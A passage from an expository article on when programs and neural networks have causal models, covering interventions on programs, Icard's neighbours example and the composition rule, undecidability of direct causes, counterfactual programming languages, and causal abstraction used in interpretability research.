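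For continuous systems, Peters and Halpern propose a more general model that doesn't need mechanisms. It lists the possible outcomes for each input and each allowed intervention. The only requirement is that when an intervention sets a variable to a value, the variable has that value in every listed outcome. The modeller can also leave out some interventions, which would be one way to handle a Turing machine tape with two heads.

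Every program has a model of this kind, since one can list what happens in each case, but this makes the claim that programs have causal models almost trivial. The list doesn't break the computation into mechanisms, so it can't serve as a hypothesis about how a network computes its output.

A companion paper, *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (Halpern and Peters, 2021), works out which rules of causal reasoning still hold for these models. It also points out that if an intervention can have infinitely many outcomes, two different models may agree on every what-if statement that the paper's formal language can express. Unrolled programs don't have this problem because each intervention has exactly one outcome. If two unrolled programs have the same variables but behave differently, some statement about a single variable after an intervention is true of one and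 false of the other.

### When the number of variables depends on the input

Some programs create new objects as they run, so we can't list their variables in advance. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) discusses a program that models a radar screen, where an unknown number of aircraft produce identical blips. We can't use a model with variables for 20 aircraft to work out whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100.

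Their solution is to include variables for every aircraft there could be. For example, the position of the 77th aircraft is "undefined" if there are fewer than 77, which is how ⊥ is used in bubble sort. Each variable also has a time, which is a whole number, and may depend on any number of variables, even infinitely many, as long as their times are earlier. The times guarantee a unique solution, for the same reason that the steps of an unrolled program do.

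Ibeling and Icard then prove that, under certain conditions, such systems of equations are equivalent to programs. Their programs write the value of each variable on a tape and may not erase or change it afterwards, so every variable receives at most one value. Equivalence means that the program and the equations give the same values under every intervention that a computer could carry out. This is the what-if reading, and the theorem establishes it for programs that meet three further conditions:

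- The program still gives every variable a value under any such intervention.
- Forcing a variable to the value it already has makes no difference to the others.
- There is a computable way of assigning times to the variables so that causes come before their effects.

The proof obtains the equation for a variable X, called its mechanism, by holding every other variable at a chosen value, running the program and observing what it writes for X. Conversely, given the equations, a program can compute the variables one at a time from their mechanisms, first computing any earlier variables that each one needs.

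Both directions of the proof use the conditions. Ibeling and Icard also consider programs that crash under some interventions and so produce no solution. They report simple examples that have no equivalent system of equations, even when the equations are allowed to be undefined in places. So on the what-if reading, not every program has a causal model over its own variables if programs are allowed to crash. Unrolling avoids this problem when every individual operation always gives a result, because we can then write a program that records each step's values as new variables and reads them back from the tape. This program meets all three conditions.

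Even when we have the equations, we may be unable to tell which variables influence which. This was already true of some programs without loops, and Ibeling and Icard note that the question can be undecidable in infinite models too.

### When the direction of influence changes

In other programs the variables stay the same but the arrows between them change. *Causal Graphs vs. Causal Programs* (Witty and Jensen, 2018) gives an example with four numerical variables, A, B, C and D. The program first tosses a weighted coin. If the coin lands heads, the program draws a random value for A and computes C from A, with some random noise. If it lands tails, the program draws C first and computes A from C. In both cases it then computes B from A, and D from B and C.

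A single graph of these four variables would need A and C to cause each other. Witty and Jensen used an algorithm to learn a graph without cycles from the program's output. The learned model reproduced the original data fairly well. They then forced A to 5 in both the program and the model. In the program, C followed A if the coin had landed heads but kept its usual distribution if the coin had landed tails, so C's values formed separate clusters. The learned model did not reproduce these clusters and often predicted values that the program rarely produced.

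They ran the same test on a similar program without the coin toss, and the learned model gave roughly the right answers after the intervention. This suggests that the changing direction of influence caused the failure. The comparison was small and relied on looking at plots, but we don't need the experiment to see that no single graph works for both outcomes of the coin toss. A graph in which A never affects C gives the wrong answer when the coin lands heads, and one in which A always affects C gives the wrong answer when it lands tails.

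The program still has a causal model in the form of equations. The mechanism of C uses A only if the coin lands heads, and the mechanism of A uses C only if it lands tails. A graph of all the possible dependences contains a cycle, but the equations have exactly one solution for either outcome of the toss, and forcing A to 5 gives the same result as in the program. Peters and Halpern's definition would count this model as acyclic if the coin toss is part of the input, because it allows the order of the variables to depend on the input.

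We can also remove the cycle by giving each branch its own variables, as in the translation of programs without loops. The model then has one A for heads, another for tails, and a final A that selects between them. Forcing only the final A to 5 does not affect C, because C depends on the A computed in its own branch. Witty and Jensen define an intervention on A as replacing every line that assigns to A, so to reproduce it in this model we have to force both earlier copies.

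## Holding a variable fixed while a program runs

An unrolled model has a separate variable for each moment of a run. But someone who asks what would happen if B were 1 often means the B in the source code, held at 1 for the whole run. Icard made this idea precise in the 2017 paper that Millière and Buckner cite for their claim about programs and causal models.

Icard's programs are Turing machines that store their variables on a dedicated tape. There are infinitely many variables, each a whole number, and only finitely many of them differ from 0 at the start. An intervention takes the code of a program and returns new code with two changes:

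- Extra instructions at the beginning set the chosen variables to the chosen values.
- Before each original instruction, the new program checks whether the current cell belongs to a chosen variable. If it does, the program carries out the instruction but leaves the cell's contents alone.

The result of the intervention is the values the variables hold when the new program halts. Structural equations, according to Icard, describe rather than simulate, so intervening on them means changing a mechanism and then looking for a solution.

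### Two neighbours who each look once

Icard's main example is about three neighbours. Bea and Cam are each willing to help Alf if he gets into trouble, but each would rather stay at home if the other is going. Each looks once to see whether the other is on the way and, if not, gets ready and goes without looking again.

The program has five binary variables, all 0 at the start. A means that Alf is in trouble, B that Bea goes to help, C that Cam goes to help, D that Bea intends to help, and E that Cam intends to help.

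```
line 1:  if A = 1 and C = 0 then D = 1
line 2:  if A = 1 and B = 0 then E = 1
line 3:  B = D
line 4:  C = E
```

| Line | A held at 1 | A and B held at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 |
| 2 | B is 0, so E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays at 0 |
| 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays at 1 |
| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays at 0 |

The two runs correspond to two English sentences that Icard thinks we could accept together: both neighbours would go if Alf were in trouble, but Cam would stay at home if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help.

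The result of the second run depends on holding B fixed from the start. *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* also treats interventions as changes to code, but its basic intervention replaces each line that assigns to the variable. Here that would change line 3 to B = 1, but line 2 would still read B's starting value of 0, so Cam would go after all. The two definitions agree for that paper's example program because it assigns each variable once, before any other line reads it.

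### The composition rule

The neighbours' program violates a rule that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, calls composition. Suppose that setting A to 1 would make both B and C equal to 1. Under this rule, setting both A and B to 1 would also make C equal to 1, since B would have been 1 anyway.

Equations that have exactly one solution under every intervention always satisfy the rule. Suppose we replace the mechanism of A with the constant 1, and B and C are both 1 in the solution. If we then replace the mechanism of B with the constant 1 as well, the old solution still satisfies every mechanism we left alone, and it satisfies the new one because B was already 1. The new model has only one solution, so it must be the old one, and C is still 1.

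So no such system of equations with a single variable for B gives the program's answers, however many hidden variables we add.

The program breaks the rule because it uses the single name B for the variable's value at different times. Line 2 reads B before line 3 writes it. Since the program has no loops, two copies of B are enough, one for its value before line 3 and one for its value afterwards. The same is true of C, with line 4 as the dividing point.

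| Variable | Mechanism | A forced to 1 | A and final B forced to 1 | A and both copies of B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | input | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Starting C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 if A is 1 and starting C is 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 if A is 1 and starting B is 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final B | copies D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final C | copies E | 1 | 1 | 0 |

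Forcing only the final B leaves the final C at 1, as composition requires. Forcing both copies of B changes the final C to 0, but this doesn't violate composition, which applies only when we force variables to values they would have had anyway. With A at 1, the starting B would have been 0, and we forced it to a different value.

We could instead keep one variable for B and let its value be B's whole history. With A held at 1, that history is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which lists B's value at the start and after each line. Holding B at 1 replaces it with 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, a different value, so composition again holds. The histories depend on one another in a cycle, as they did when we merged the passes of bubble sort.

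Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, accept that the example relies on an ambiguity about when Bea is going to help, and that adding times to the variables removes it. They think requiring times everywhere would be too strict, because people usually leave them out and we may not know the internal order of events in a system we can only use as a black box. For example, an image generator might draw a blue sky and clouds when asked for a cityscape, but no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

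That is a good reason to study the weaker logic if the aim is to understand everyday conditionals or black boxes. It matters less for someone who has the program's code, because the code already gives the order of the steps.

### Merged values

Ibeling and Icard's later paper, *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), describes a general source of such failures. It compares equations with the approach associated with the statistician Donald Rubin. A Rubin causal model lists, for each individual, what would happen under each intervention of interest, and this list doesn't have to obey composition.

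They use doses of aspirin to illustrate merging several treatments into one. Suppose someone has taken 300 mg and still has a headache, but 600 mg would have cured it. If we describe both doses as "took aspirin", this person took aspirin and has a headache. Yet if an experimenter made them take aspirin by giving them 600 mg, they would have no headache. Composition fails because one description covers two treatments with different effects.

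Ibeling and Icard prove that this accounts for every failure. Any Rubin causal model that can't come from equations with unique solutions can be obtained by merging variables or values in a model that does. In the neighbours' program, the description "Bea goes to help" merges the case where she sets off after Cam has looked with the case where she was on her way all along.

The theorem also covers reversibility, a second rule that such equations obey. Suppose that holding C at 1 would make B equal to 0, and holding B at 0 would make C equal to 1. Then B must be 0 when we hold neither. The neighbours' program breaks this rule too. With A at 1, each neighbour stays at home if the other is already helping and goes if the other isn't, but both go when neither is held fixed.

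### What the example means for programs as causal models

Icard's paper supports Millière and Buckner's sentence if the program itself counts as the causal model. His definition of an intervention applies to any program, and the intervention's result is defined whenever the altered program halts.

If a causal model has to be a system of equations, the paper contains a counterexample to the simplest version of the claim. No system of equations with unique solutions and one variable for each name in the source code correctly answers every what-if question about the neighbours' program. The run reading is still true, as is the what-if reading for the unrolled model. But the unrolled model needs a rule that translates "hold B at 1" into forcing every copy of B to 1. Forcing only the final copy leads to the wrong prediction that Cam goes, even with the right equations.

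This qualifies a suggestion by Geiger and colleagues, who cite Icard's paper and the later equivalence theorem as evidence that programs and causal models correspond closely. They propose using one variable per tape cell of a Turing machine, but the machine can read a cell, rewrite it and read it again, so this can break composition just as B does. Their formal definition uses equations without cycles, which always satisfy composition. The proposal fits that definition if each cell has a separate variable for every step, and Geiger and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can sometimes unravel a cyclic system through time in this way.

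### Direct causes and a cycle

Icard also defines causal graphs for programs. X is a direct cause of Y if two interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed, and differ only in the value they give X, lead to different final values of Y. Both runs must halt, since otherwise there would not be two final values to compare.

In the neighbours' program, A and C are direct causes of D. If we hold C at 0, for example, changing A from 0 to 1 changes D from 0 to 1. In the same way, A and B are direct causes of E, D is a direct cause of B, and E is a direct cause of C. A isn't a direct cause of B, because it can't affect B while we hold D fixed.

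These arrows form a cycle, B → E → C → D → B, although the program has no loop and runs each line once. The cycle appears because one node represents both B's value before line 3, where the arrow out of B starts, and its value afterwards, where the arrow into B ends. If each value has its own node, the graph has no cycle.

We can also try to read a mechanism for each variable from the program by holding all the others. This gives four equations:

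- D is 1 if A is 1 and C is 0, and otherwise 0.
- E is 1 if A is 1 and B is 0, and otherwise 0.
- B copies D.
- C copies E.

If A and B are both 1, the equations correctly make C equal to 0. But if we set only A to 1, they have two solutions, one where only Bea goes and one where only Cam goes. In the program both go, which is not a solution. So the equations together get the ordinary run wrong, even though each one correctly describes what happens when we hold everything else fixed.

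### No general test for a direct cause

With five binary variables, we can find every direct cause by trying every combination of values. Icard proves that no method works for every program. The problem is semi-decidable, so a search can always confirm that X is a direct cause of Y if it is, but may run forever if it isn't.

The search goes through all pairs of interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed and differ only in the value of X. Each pair has a finite description, so we can list the pairs. Some runs may never halt, so the search can't finish one pair before starting the next. Instead it runs the first pair for one step, then the first two pairs for two steps, and so on. If any pair halts with different values of Y, the search will eventually find it.

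No method can also confirm every negative answer. Given any Turing machine M, we can write a program that runs M for X steps in separate working memory, then sets Y to 1 if M has halted and to 0 if it hasn't. If M halts after 500 steps, changing X from 499 to 500 changes Y. If M never halts, Y is always 0 and X is not a direct cause of it. A general test for direct causes would therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which Turing proved impossible. Icard's proof uses a related problem, whether a machine computes a constant function. The version here shows that no general test exists even for programs that always halt.

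Because the search eventually confirms every arrow, a computer can list all the arrows in a program's graph, though the list may never end. Graphs with this property are called computably enumerable. Icard also proves the converse, that every computably enumerable graph is the graph of some program.

The program in his sketch of the proof needs a repair. If the graph is the chain X1 → X2 → X3, that program also makes X1 a direct cause of X3. A corrected program only has to behave properly when an intervention holds every variable but one:

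1. Try to change X1, then X2, and so on, until a variable changes. Call this variable Xj.
2. List the arrows of the desired graph one at a time.
3. As soon as the list reaches an arrow to Xj from some variable Xi that isn't 0, copy Xi into Xj and halt.

Suppose the graph has an arrow from Xi to Xj, and we hold the other held variables at 0. Xj ends as 1 if we hold Xi at 1 and as 2 if we hold Xi at 2, so Xi is a direct cause of Xj. If there is no such arrow, the program never uses the value of Xi to set Xj, so changing Xi in this way doesn't change Xj.

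Every graph with finitely many variables is computably enumerable, because we can list its arrows. A program can therefore have any finite graph, with or without cycles.

### The logic of held variables

Ibeling and Icard's 2018 paper identifies which rules of what-if reasoning hold for every program, given that composition can fail. In their notation, [α]β means that if we hold variables at the values α specifies, β is true at the end of every run that halts. If no run halts, the statement counts as true. Some of their programs are nondeterministic, so one intervention may allow several runs.

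Two axioms hold for all programs:

- **R:** [α]α. A variable that we hold at a value has that value at the end.
- **K:** If [α](β → γ) and [α]β, then [α]γ. If holding α would make β true, and would make γ true whenever β is, then it would make γ true.

Two more hold for narrower classes:

- **F:** In a program that never chooses between branches, if some halting run ends with β true, then every halting run does.
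- **D:** In a program that always halts, if every halting run ends with β true, then at least one halting run does.

The axioms for each class, together with propositional logic and a rule for replacing β with anything it entails, prove exactly the statements that hold for every program in that class. Composition isn't one of these statements, even for deterministic programs that always halt.

The proof uses the fact that a program can detect an intervention on itself. It tries to change a variable and checks whether the change worked. Here is a small example in which B starts at 1:

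```
old = B
B = 1 − B
if B = old then C = 1, else C = 0
B = old
```

An ordinary run ends with B = 1 and C = 0. If we hold B at 1 throughout, the second line has no effect and C ends as 1. So holding a variable at the value it both starts and ends with can change the result. The unrolled model has a separate copy of B for each moment, and in an ordinary run these copies have the values 1, 0 and 1. Forcing each copy to its ordinary value changes nothing, but holding B at 1 changes the middle copy from 0 to 1.

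A program that runs this check on each variable can work out exactly which intervention is in force and then look up what to do. For any list of what-if statements consistent with the axioms, Ibeling and Icard can write such a program that makes every statement on the list true. These programs need only bounded memory, so the weakness of the logic doesn't come from allowing programs unlimited memory.

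The same construction shows that deciding whether some program makes a given statement true is NP-complete, as is the corresponding problem for ordinary propositional logic. A computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast method of finding one in every case. We need only search the look-up programs, whose length grows at most with the cube of the statement's length and whose behaviour we can read from their code. In contrast, no algorithm can decide in general whether a particular program has a halting run that makes β true when we hold α, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

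Ibeling and Icard credit Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors with finding similar failures in neural networks in 1991. Balkenius and Gärdenfors studied conditionals in certain networks by clamping a node at a value, and found that some standard principles of reasoning failed.

### When programs and equations agree

Ibeling and Icard's 2019 equivalence theorem excludes all these cases. It covers only programs that write each variable at most once, so they can't flip a variable and flip it back. That restriction alone doesn't exclude the neighbours, because a program could check whether the cell for B was still blank before determining what Cam does.

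The theorem therefore also requires that holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway doesn't change the other variables. This requirement is the composition rule itself, stated as a condition on programs, so the theorem doesn't show that programs in general obey it.

For programs that meet all the theorem's conditions, Ibeling and Icard add two more axioms, composition and one that rules out cycles of influence. The enlarged system is again complete, and deciding whether a statement is true in some model is still NP-complete. The system's rules include all the principles about counterfactuals used in a well-known algorithm for working out causal effects from data, so those principles hold for these programs.

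### A race between a tortoise and a hare

Icard handles chance by giving the program a second tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once we know the bits, the run is completely determined, so the definition of an intervention needs no change. His example is a race, with T(t) and H(t) for the positions of the tortoise and the hare at time t:

```
T(0) = 1, H(0) = 0
while H(t) < T(t):
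    T(t + 1) = T(t) + 1
    H(t + 1) = H(t)
    with probability 1/4:
        H(t + 1) = H(t) + a random whole number from 1 to 7
```

The probability that the hare has caught up by time 2 is about 0.36. It catches up at time 1 if it jumps at least 2, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14. If it stays at 0, with probability 3/4, it then has to jump at least 3, which has probability 5/28. If it jumps exactly 1, with probability 1/28, it then has to jump at least 2, which has probability 3/14. The 0.36 includes races that end at time 1, in which neither animal gets a position at time 2.

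If we force H(1) to be 1, the hare can no longer win at time 1, and only the last of these jumps can help it. The chance falls to 3/14, or about 0.21.

Here, observing that H(1) is 1 would give the same answer as forcing it to be 1, because the program sets H(1) before anything that H(1) affects. Observing and forcing give different answers when we infer an earlier value from a later one. If we observe that H(2) is 1, the hare made its single step at time 1 or time 2 with equal probability, so the chance that H(1) was 1 is 1/2. If we force H(2) to be 1, we learn nothing about the past, so the chance that H(1) is 1 remains 1/28.

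Icard describes the program's causal graph as two separate chains, one for each animal. By his own definition, the graph has more arrows than that, because the loop compares the animals' positions. Suppose we hold H(1) at 1. If T(1) is 2, the race continues and the hare gets a position at time 2. If T(1) is 1, the race is over and H(2) keeps its default value of 0. T(1) is therefore a direct cause of H(2).

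The hare moves 1 place per step on average, as fast as the tortoise, and with probability 1 it eventually catches up. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, there would be some chance that the race would never end. Icard doesn't want to exclude such programs, which may be practically indistinguishable from ones that do end. The probabilities of their final results can add up to less than 1, and in general we can only approximate each probability from below, by running the program for longer and longer.

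The search for direct causes carries over to random programs only if the program halts with probability 1 under the interventions the search compares, although Icard writes that his results about graphs carry over without change. He defines a direct cause in a random program as one that changes the probabilities of Y. Consider a program that always leaves Y at 0. If X is 0, it halts at once. If X is 1, it tosses a coin, halts on heads, and on tails waits for another machine M to halt. If M halts, the chance of ending with Y = 0 is 1 for both values of X. If M never halts, the chance is 1 when X is 0 and 1/2 when X is 1. X is therefore a direct cause of Y exactly when M runs forever, and no search can confirm in general that a machine runs forever.

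### What would have happened in the same race

Suppose that we watched a race in which the hare was at 0, 1, 1 and 4 at times 0 to 3, and so caught the tortoise at 4. Would it have caught up by then if it hadn't moved at time 1? Icard answers with a procedure from Pearl that has three steps:

1. **Abduction:** Use the observations to work out what the random choices were. The hare jumped 1, then stayed still, then jumped 3.
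2. **Action:** Intervene to make the supposition true, here by forcing H(1) to be 0.
3. **Prediction:** Run the altered program with the same random choices.

| Time | Tortoise | Hare in the observed race | Random choice | Hare with H(1) forced to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | jump 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | no jump | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | jump 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | race already over | unknown | 3, or more if it jumps |

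The hare would have been at 3 when the tortoise was at 4, so it would not have caught up by time 3. The observed race ended before time 4, so it gives no information about the next random choice. To catch up by time 4, the hare would have to jump at least 2, which has probability 3/14.

Skipping abduction gives a different answer. If we force H(1) to be 0 in a new race, the chance that the hare catches up by time 4 is about 0.38. In the observed race it is 0.21, because we know the hare stayed still at time 2 and its next jump was too short.

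Icard applies the same procedure to the claim that motivated the paper, that if there had been another five students, they would all be prepared. Students are prepared if they have their own pencil or there are enough spares for everyone who needs one. Perhaps the school always supplies one spare per student, or perhaps there just happened to be enough.

Suppose these two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, and that without a guaranteed supply there is a 10% chance that everyone is prepared. Once we learn that everyone is prepared, the probability of a guaranteed supply rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. We then add five to the number of students and run the program again. With a guaranteed supply, the extra students get pencils too, so the sentence has a probability of at least 0.91. The intervention increases a variable instead of fixing it at a constant, and it brings a new set of variables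 into use for each extra student.

### A programming language for counterfactuals

*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) introduces OmegaC, a programming language for counterfactual questions. Its do operator gives the value one variable would have had if another had been different, and users can combine it with observations.

This is difficult in most programming languages because they store a variable's value but not its definition. If a program sets x = 0 and then y = x, they store only the number 0 for y, so changing x to 1 afterwards has no effect on y. OmegaC instead stores the definition of y, along with the definitions that y uses. The do operator can then replace the definition of x and recompute y.

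One OmegaC example is a guessing game. The player picks a number, the computer draws a number from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. Suppose a player picked 1 and lost. The draw must have been 3, 4, 5 or 6, and picking 4 wins for the first three of these, so 4 would have won with probability 3/4. If we didn't know that the player had lost, the probability would be 3/7. OmegaC applies the observation (the loss) to the actual game and the intervention (picking 4) to a copy with the same draw.

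A larger example starts from one frame of video in which a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The program contains a model of the car, the driver, the pedestrian and the camera. It infers how fast the car was probably going, then reruns the scene with the car at the speed limit. In this invented case, the car would probably have hit the pedestrian at that speed too.

Tavares and colleagues also prove that the do operator lets the language express things it otherwise couldn't. They give two expressions that behave identically in every program without the operator but differently in a program that uses it. Similarly, only an intervention on the intermediate sum could distinguish the two programs for adding three numbers.

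The operator works only on named variables that are accessible where the user asks the question. It can't reach x + 2 inside 2(x + 2), or a variable inside a function, unless the programmer rewrites the code. Tavares and colleagues used a recursive procedure to model a patient's blood sugar over a day, and wanted to change how much the patient ate at a single moment. They passed the patient's state at every step through an extra function that normally returns it unchanged, and intervened by replacing that function with one that acts only at the chosen time. The programmer has to provide for such questions in advance, whereas an unrolled model already has a variable for each step.

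Reusing the random choices is harder when an intervention changes which lines run. Suppose the hare drew a random number only when it was awake, and we ask what would have happened if it had slept through the first step. If the program takes its random bits from a tape in order, as Icard's machines do, the second step would use the bits that originally determined the first jump. The hare's later moves would then change only because they used different bits. OmegaC avoids this by tying each random choice to a place in the program's structure, so the second step gets the same draw whether or not the first draw happens.

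## When an algorithm correctly describes a neural network

A feed-forward neural network avoids most of the trouble that loops and repeated assignments cause in programs. Activity passes through its layers in one direction, and the network computes each unit once per run, so the causal model needs only one variable per unit. The weights determine the mechanisms that relate these variables. A language model runs its layers again for each new piece of text, but we can unroll it like a loop, with a separate copy of each unit for each position in the text.

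The harder question is when a much smaller causal model, such as the circuit that compares two pairs, correctly describes the network.

### A network with thirteen units

Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand for the pair-comparison task. It has four inputs, x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output, Y. We restrict the inputs to 0 and 1 for now. Every later unit applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

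The first hidden layer computes the difference within each pair, in both directions:

- G1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and G2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- G3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and G4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one of G1 and G2 is positive, so their sum is a = |x1 − x2|. In the same way, G3 and G4 add up to b = |x3 − x4|. The second hidden layer then computes K1 = ReLU(a − b), K2 = ReLU(b − a), K3 = a and K4 = b. The output adds K1 and K2 with weight 1, and K3 and K4 with weight −0.99, which gives

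Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means that the two pairs stand in the same relation, and a positive output means that they don't.

| Input | G1 to G4 | a, b | K1 to K4 | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
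| 1, 0, 1, 0, with G3 and G4 forced to 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |

For inputs of 0 and 1, |a − b| alone would give the right answers. The negative weights help with other numbers. If the first pair differs by 3 and the second by 1, both pairs are unequal, so the answer should be yes, but |a − b| is 2. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes the total negative, so Y is 0, as it should be.

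### Two routes to the same result

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but experiments with diets that changed it gave conflicting results. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) attributes the conflict to adding two kinds of cholesterol into one total. The current consensus is that one kind, LDL, is harmful and the other, HDL, is protective. If one diet raises LDL and another raises HDL by the same amount, they raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart. A model with total cholesterol as the only cause of heart disease can't be right about both diets.

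To rule out such cases, Rubenstein and colleagues defined a relation between causal models called exact transformation. It uses two maps. The first, τ, takes each state of the low-level model L to a state of the high-level model H, where a state gives every variable a value. The second, ω, takes interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

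τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i)).

Here L_i is the low-level model after the intervention, and Solve gives a model's solution. On the left, we intervene on the low-level model and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the high-level model. Both must give the same high-level state.

The last row of the table shows the first route for one intervention on the network. We give the network the input 1, 0, 1, 0 and force G3 and G4 to 0, the values they have when the second pair is equal. The network then outputs no. For the second route, we translate the intervention to "set B2 to 1" and run the circuit, which also outputs no.

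Rubenstein and colleagues, whose definition also covers random variables, add a condition on ω. If one low-level intervention extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must extend the other's translation. In one of their examples, the high-level variable is the sum of X1 and X2, and X1 is normally 1. Setting X2 to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X1 to 0 as well makes it 0. The second low-level intervention extends the first, but its translation sets the sum to 0, which contradicts the first translation's value of 1.

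We can sometimes simplify a causal model by replacing groups of variables with their averages. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that this works for two groups when the first influences the second through weighted sums and every variable in the first has the same total influence on the second. Raising the first group's average then has the same effect on the second group's average whichever variables we raise. By contrast, the effect of raising total cholesterol depends heavily on which kind of cholesterol we raise.

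### Deriving one map from the other

The equation is too easy to satisfy if we can choose the state map τ and the intervention map ω independently. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give an example with two models of two variables each. In the first model X2 copies X1, and in the second the variables are unconnected. The only interventions allowed are setting X1 in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. τ leaves every state unchanged, and ω translates "set X1 to 1" as "set both to 1". The equation then holds in both directions, so each model is an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link.

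Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. To translate a low-level intervention, we take all the low-level states in which the variables it fixes have the values it sets, and apply τ to each. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the translation is the intervention that fixes those variables at those values. Otherwise the low-level intervention has no translation. They also require every high-level state to correspond to at least one low-level state, because otherwise the supposedly simpler model could contain invented details.

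In the small network, this rule correctly translates forcing G3 and G4 to 0 as forcing B2 to 1, but it gives strange results for some other interventions. If we force K1 to 5, every state of the circuit is still possible, because no variable in the circuit corresponds to K1, so the rule translates the intervention as doing nothing. But on the input 1, 0, 1, 0, forcing K1 to 5 raises Y from 0 to 3.02 and changes the answer. Forcing G1 alone to 0 causes the same problem, since B1 can still be either 0 or 1.

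Beckers and Halpern give a similar example from physics, in which the low-level variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass changes both energies, but the rule counts it as no intervention because a suitable velocity and height could still produce any values of the two energies. They suggest allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables together.

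Geiger, Harding and Icard do the same for networks by considering only interventions on whole groups of units that correspond to a high-level variable. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to know which procedure the network follows. But the circuit then makes no prediction about a fault in K1, so an engineer worried about such faults would need a more detailed model.

### Alignment and constructive abstraction

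Interpretability researchers mostly use a special case of exact transformation that starts from an alignment. An alignment assigns a group of low-level variables to each high-level variable, with a rule for reading off the high-level value from the group. The groups may not overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to none of them. For the network and the circuit, the alignment is:

- Each input of the circuit, A1 to A4, corresponds to the network input with the same number and has the same value.
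- B1 corresponds to G1 and G2, and is 1 if they are equal.
- B2 corresponds to G3 and G4, and is 1 if they are equal.
- C corresponds to Y, and is 1 if Y is 0 or less.
- K1 to K4 correspond to nothing.

These groups and rules determine the maps τ and ω. If the equation holds for those maps, the high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level one.

We can check this for the small network without trying every intervention. When each input is 0 or 1, (G1, G2) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). It is (0, 0) when x1 equals x2, so the rule for B1 gives the value that the circuit computes. The later layers depend only on a and b, where a is 1 − B1 and b is 1 − B2. If a and b are equal, Y is 0 and C is 1. If they differ, Y is 0.01 and C is 0. This is true whether the hidden values come from the inputs or from an intervention, so the equation holds in every case.

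The argument covers only hidden states that some input can produce. If we forced G1 and G2 both to 1, which no input does, the rule would set B1 to 1 because they are equal. But a would be 2, and with b at 0 the network would output 0.02, which counts as no, while the circuit would output yes. The rule for B1 must therefore be left undefined at (1, 1).

A different rule could handle that state, for example by setting B1 to 1 only if both units are 0, but no rule works for every number a unit could hold. The state (1000, 0) would have to count as "different", because the network outputs no when the second pair is equal. The state (1, 0) of G3 and G4 would have to count as "different" for the same reason. With both states together, the circuit outputs yes, but the network outputs 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01, which means no.

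Beckers and Halpern, who defined constructive abstraction, required a rule that covers every value of the group. Geiger and colleagues let the rule leave some values out, which suits networks better. But a constructive abstraction under their definition may not apply to activations outside the range that the chosen inputs produce.

The ban on overlapping groups is a more serious restriction. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 pixels and two high-level variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts cannot differ by more than 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000 therefore prevents the left count from being 0. This abstraction is not strong, because a strong abstraction has a low-level counterpart for every high-level intervention.

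Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents examples of strong abstractions that aren't constructive. Whether these examples refute the conjecture depends on which conditions count as minor.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. In trained networks, a single unit often contributes to several high-level quantities, so there may be no separate group of units for each quantity. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the theory so that researchers can first re-describe a layer in new variables, for example by rotating its coordinates, and then look for groups among those variables.

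### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment amounts to three operations, which they call marginalisation, variable merge and value merge. Applied to the small network, they turn it into the circuit step by step:

1. Drop K1 to K4. The output now depends directly on the first hidden layer, through the formula Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)), with a = G1 + G2 and b = G3 + G4. Nine of the thirteen variables remain.
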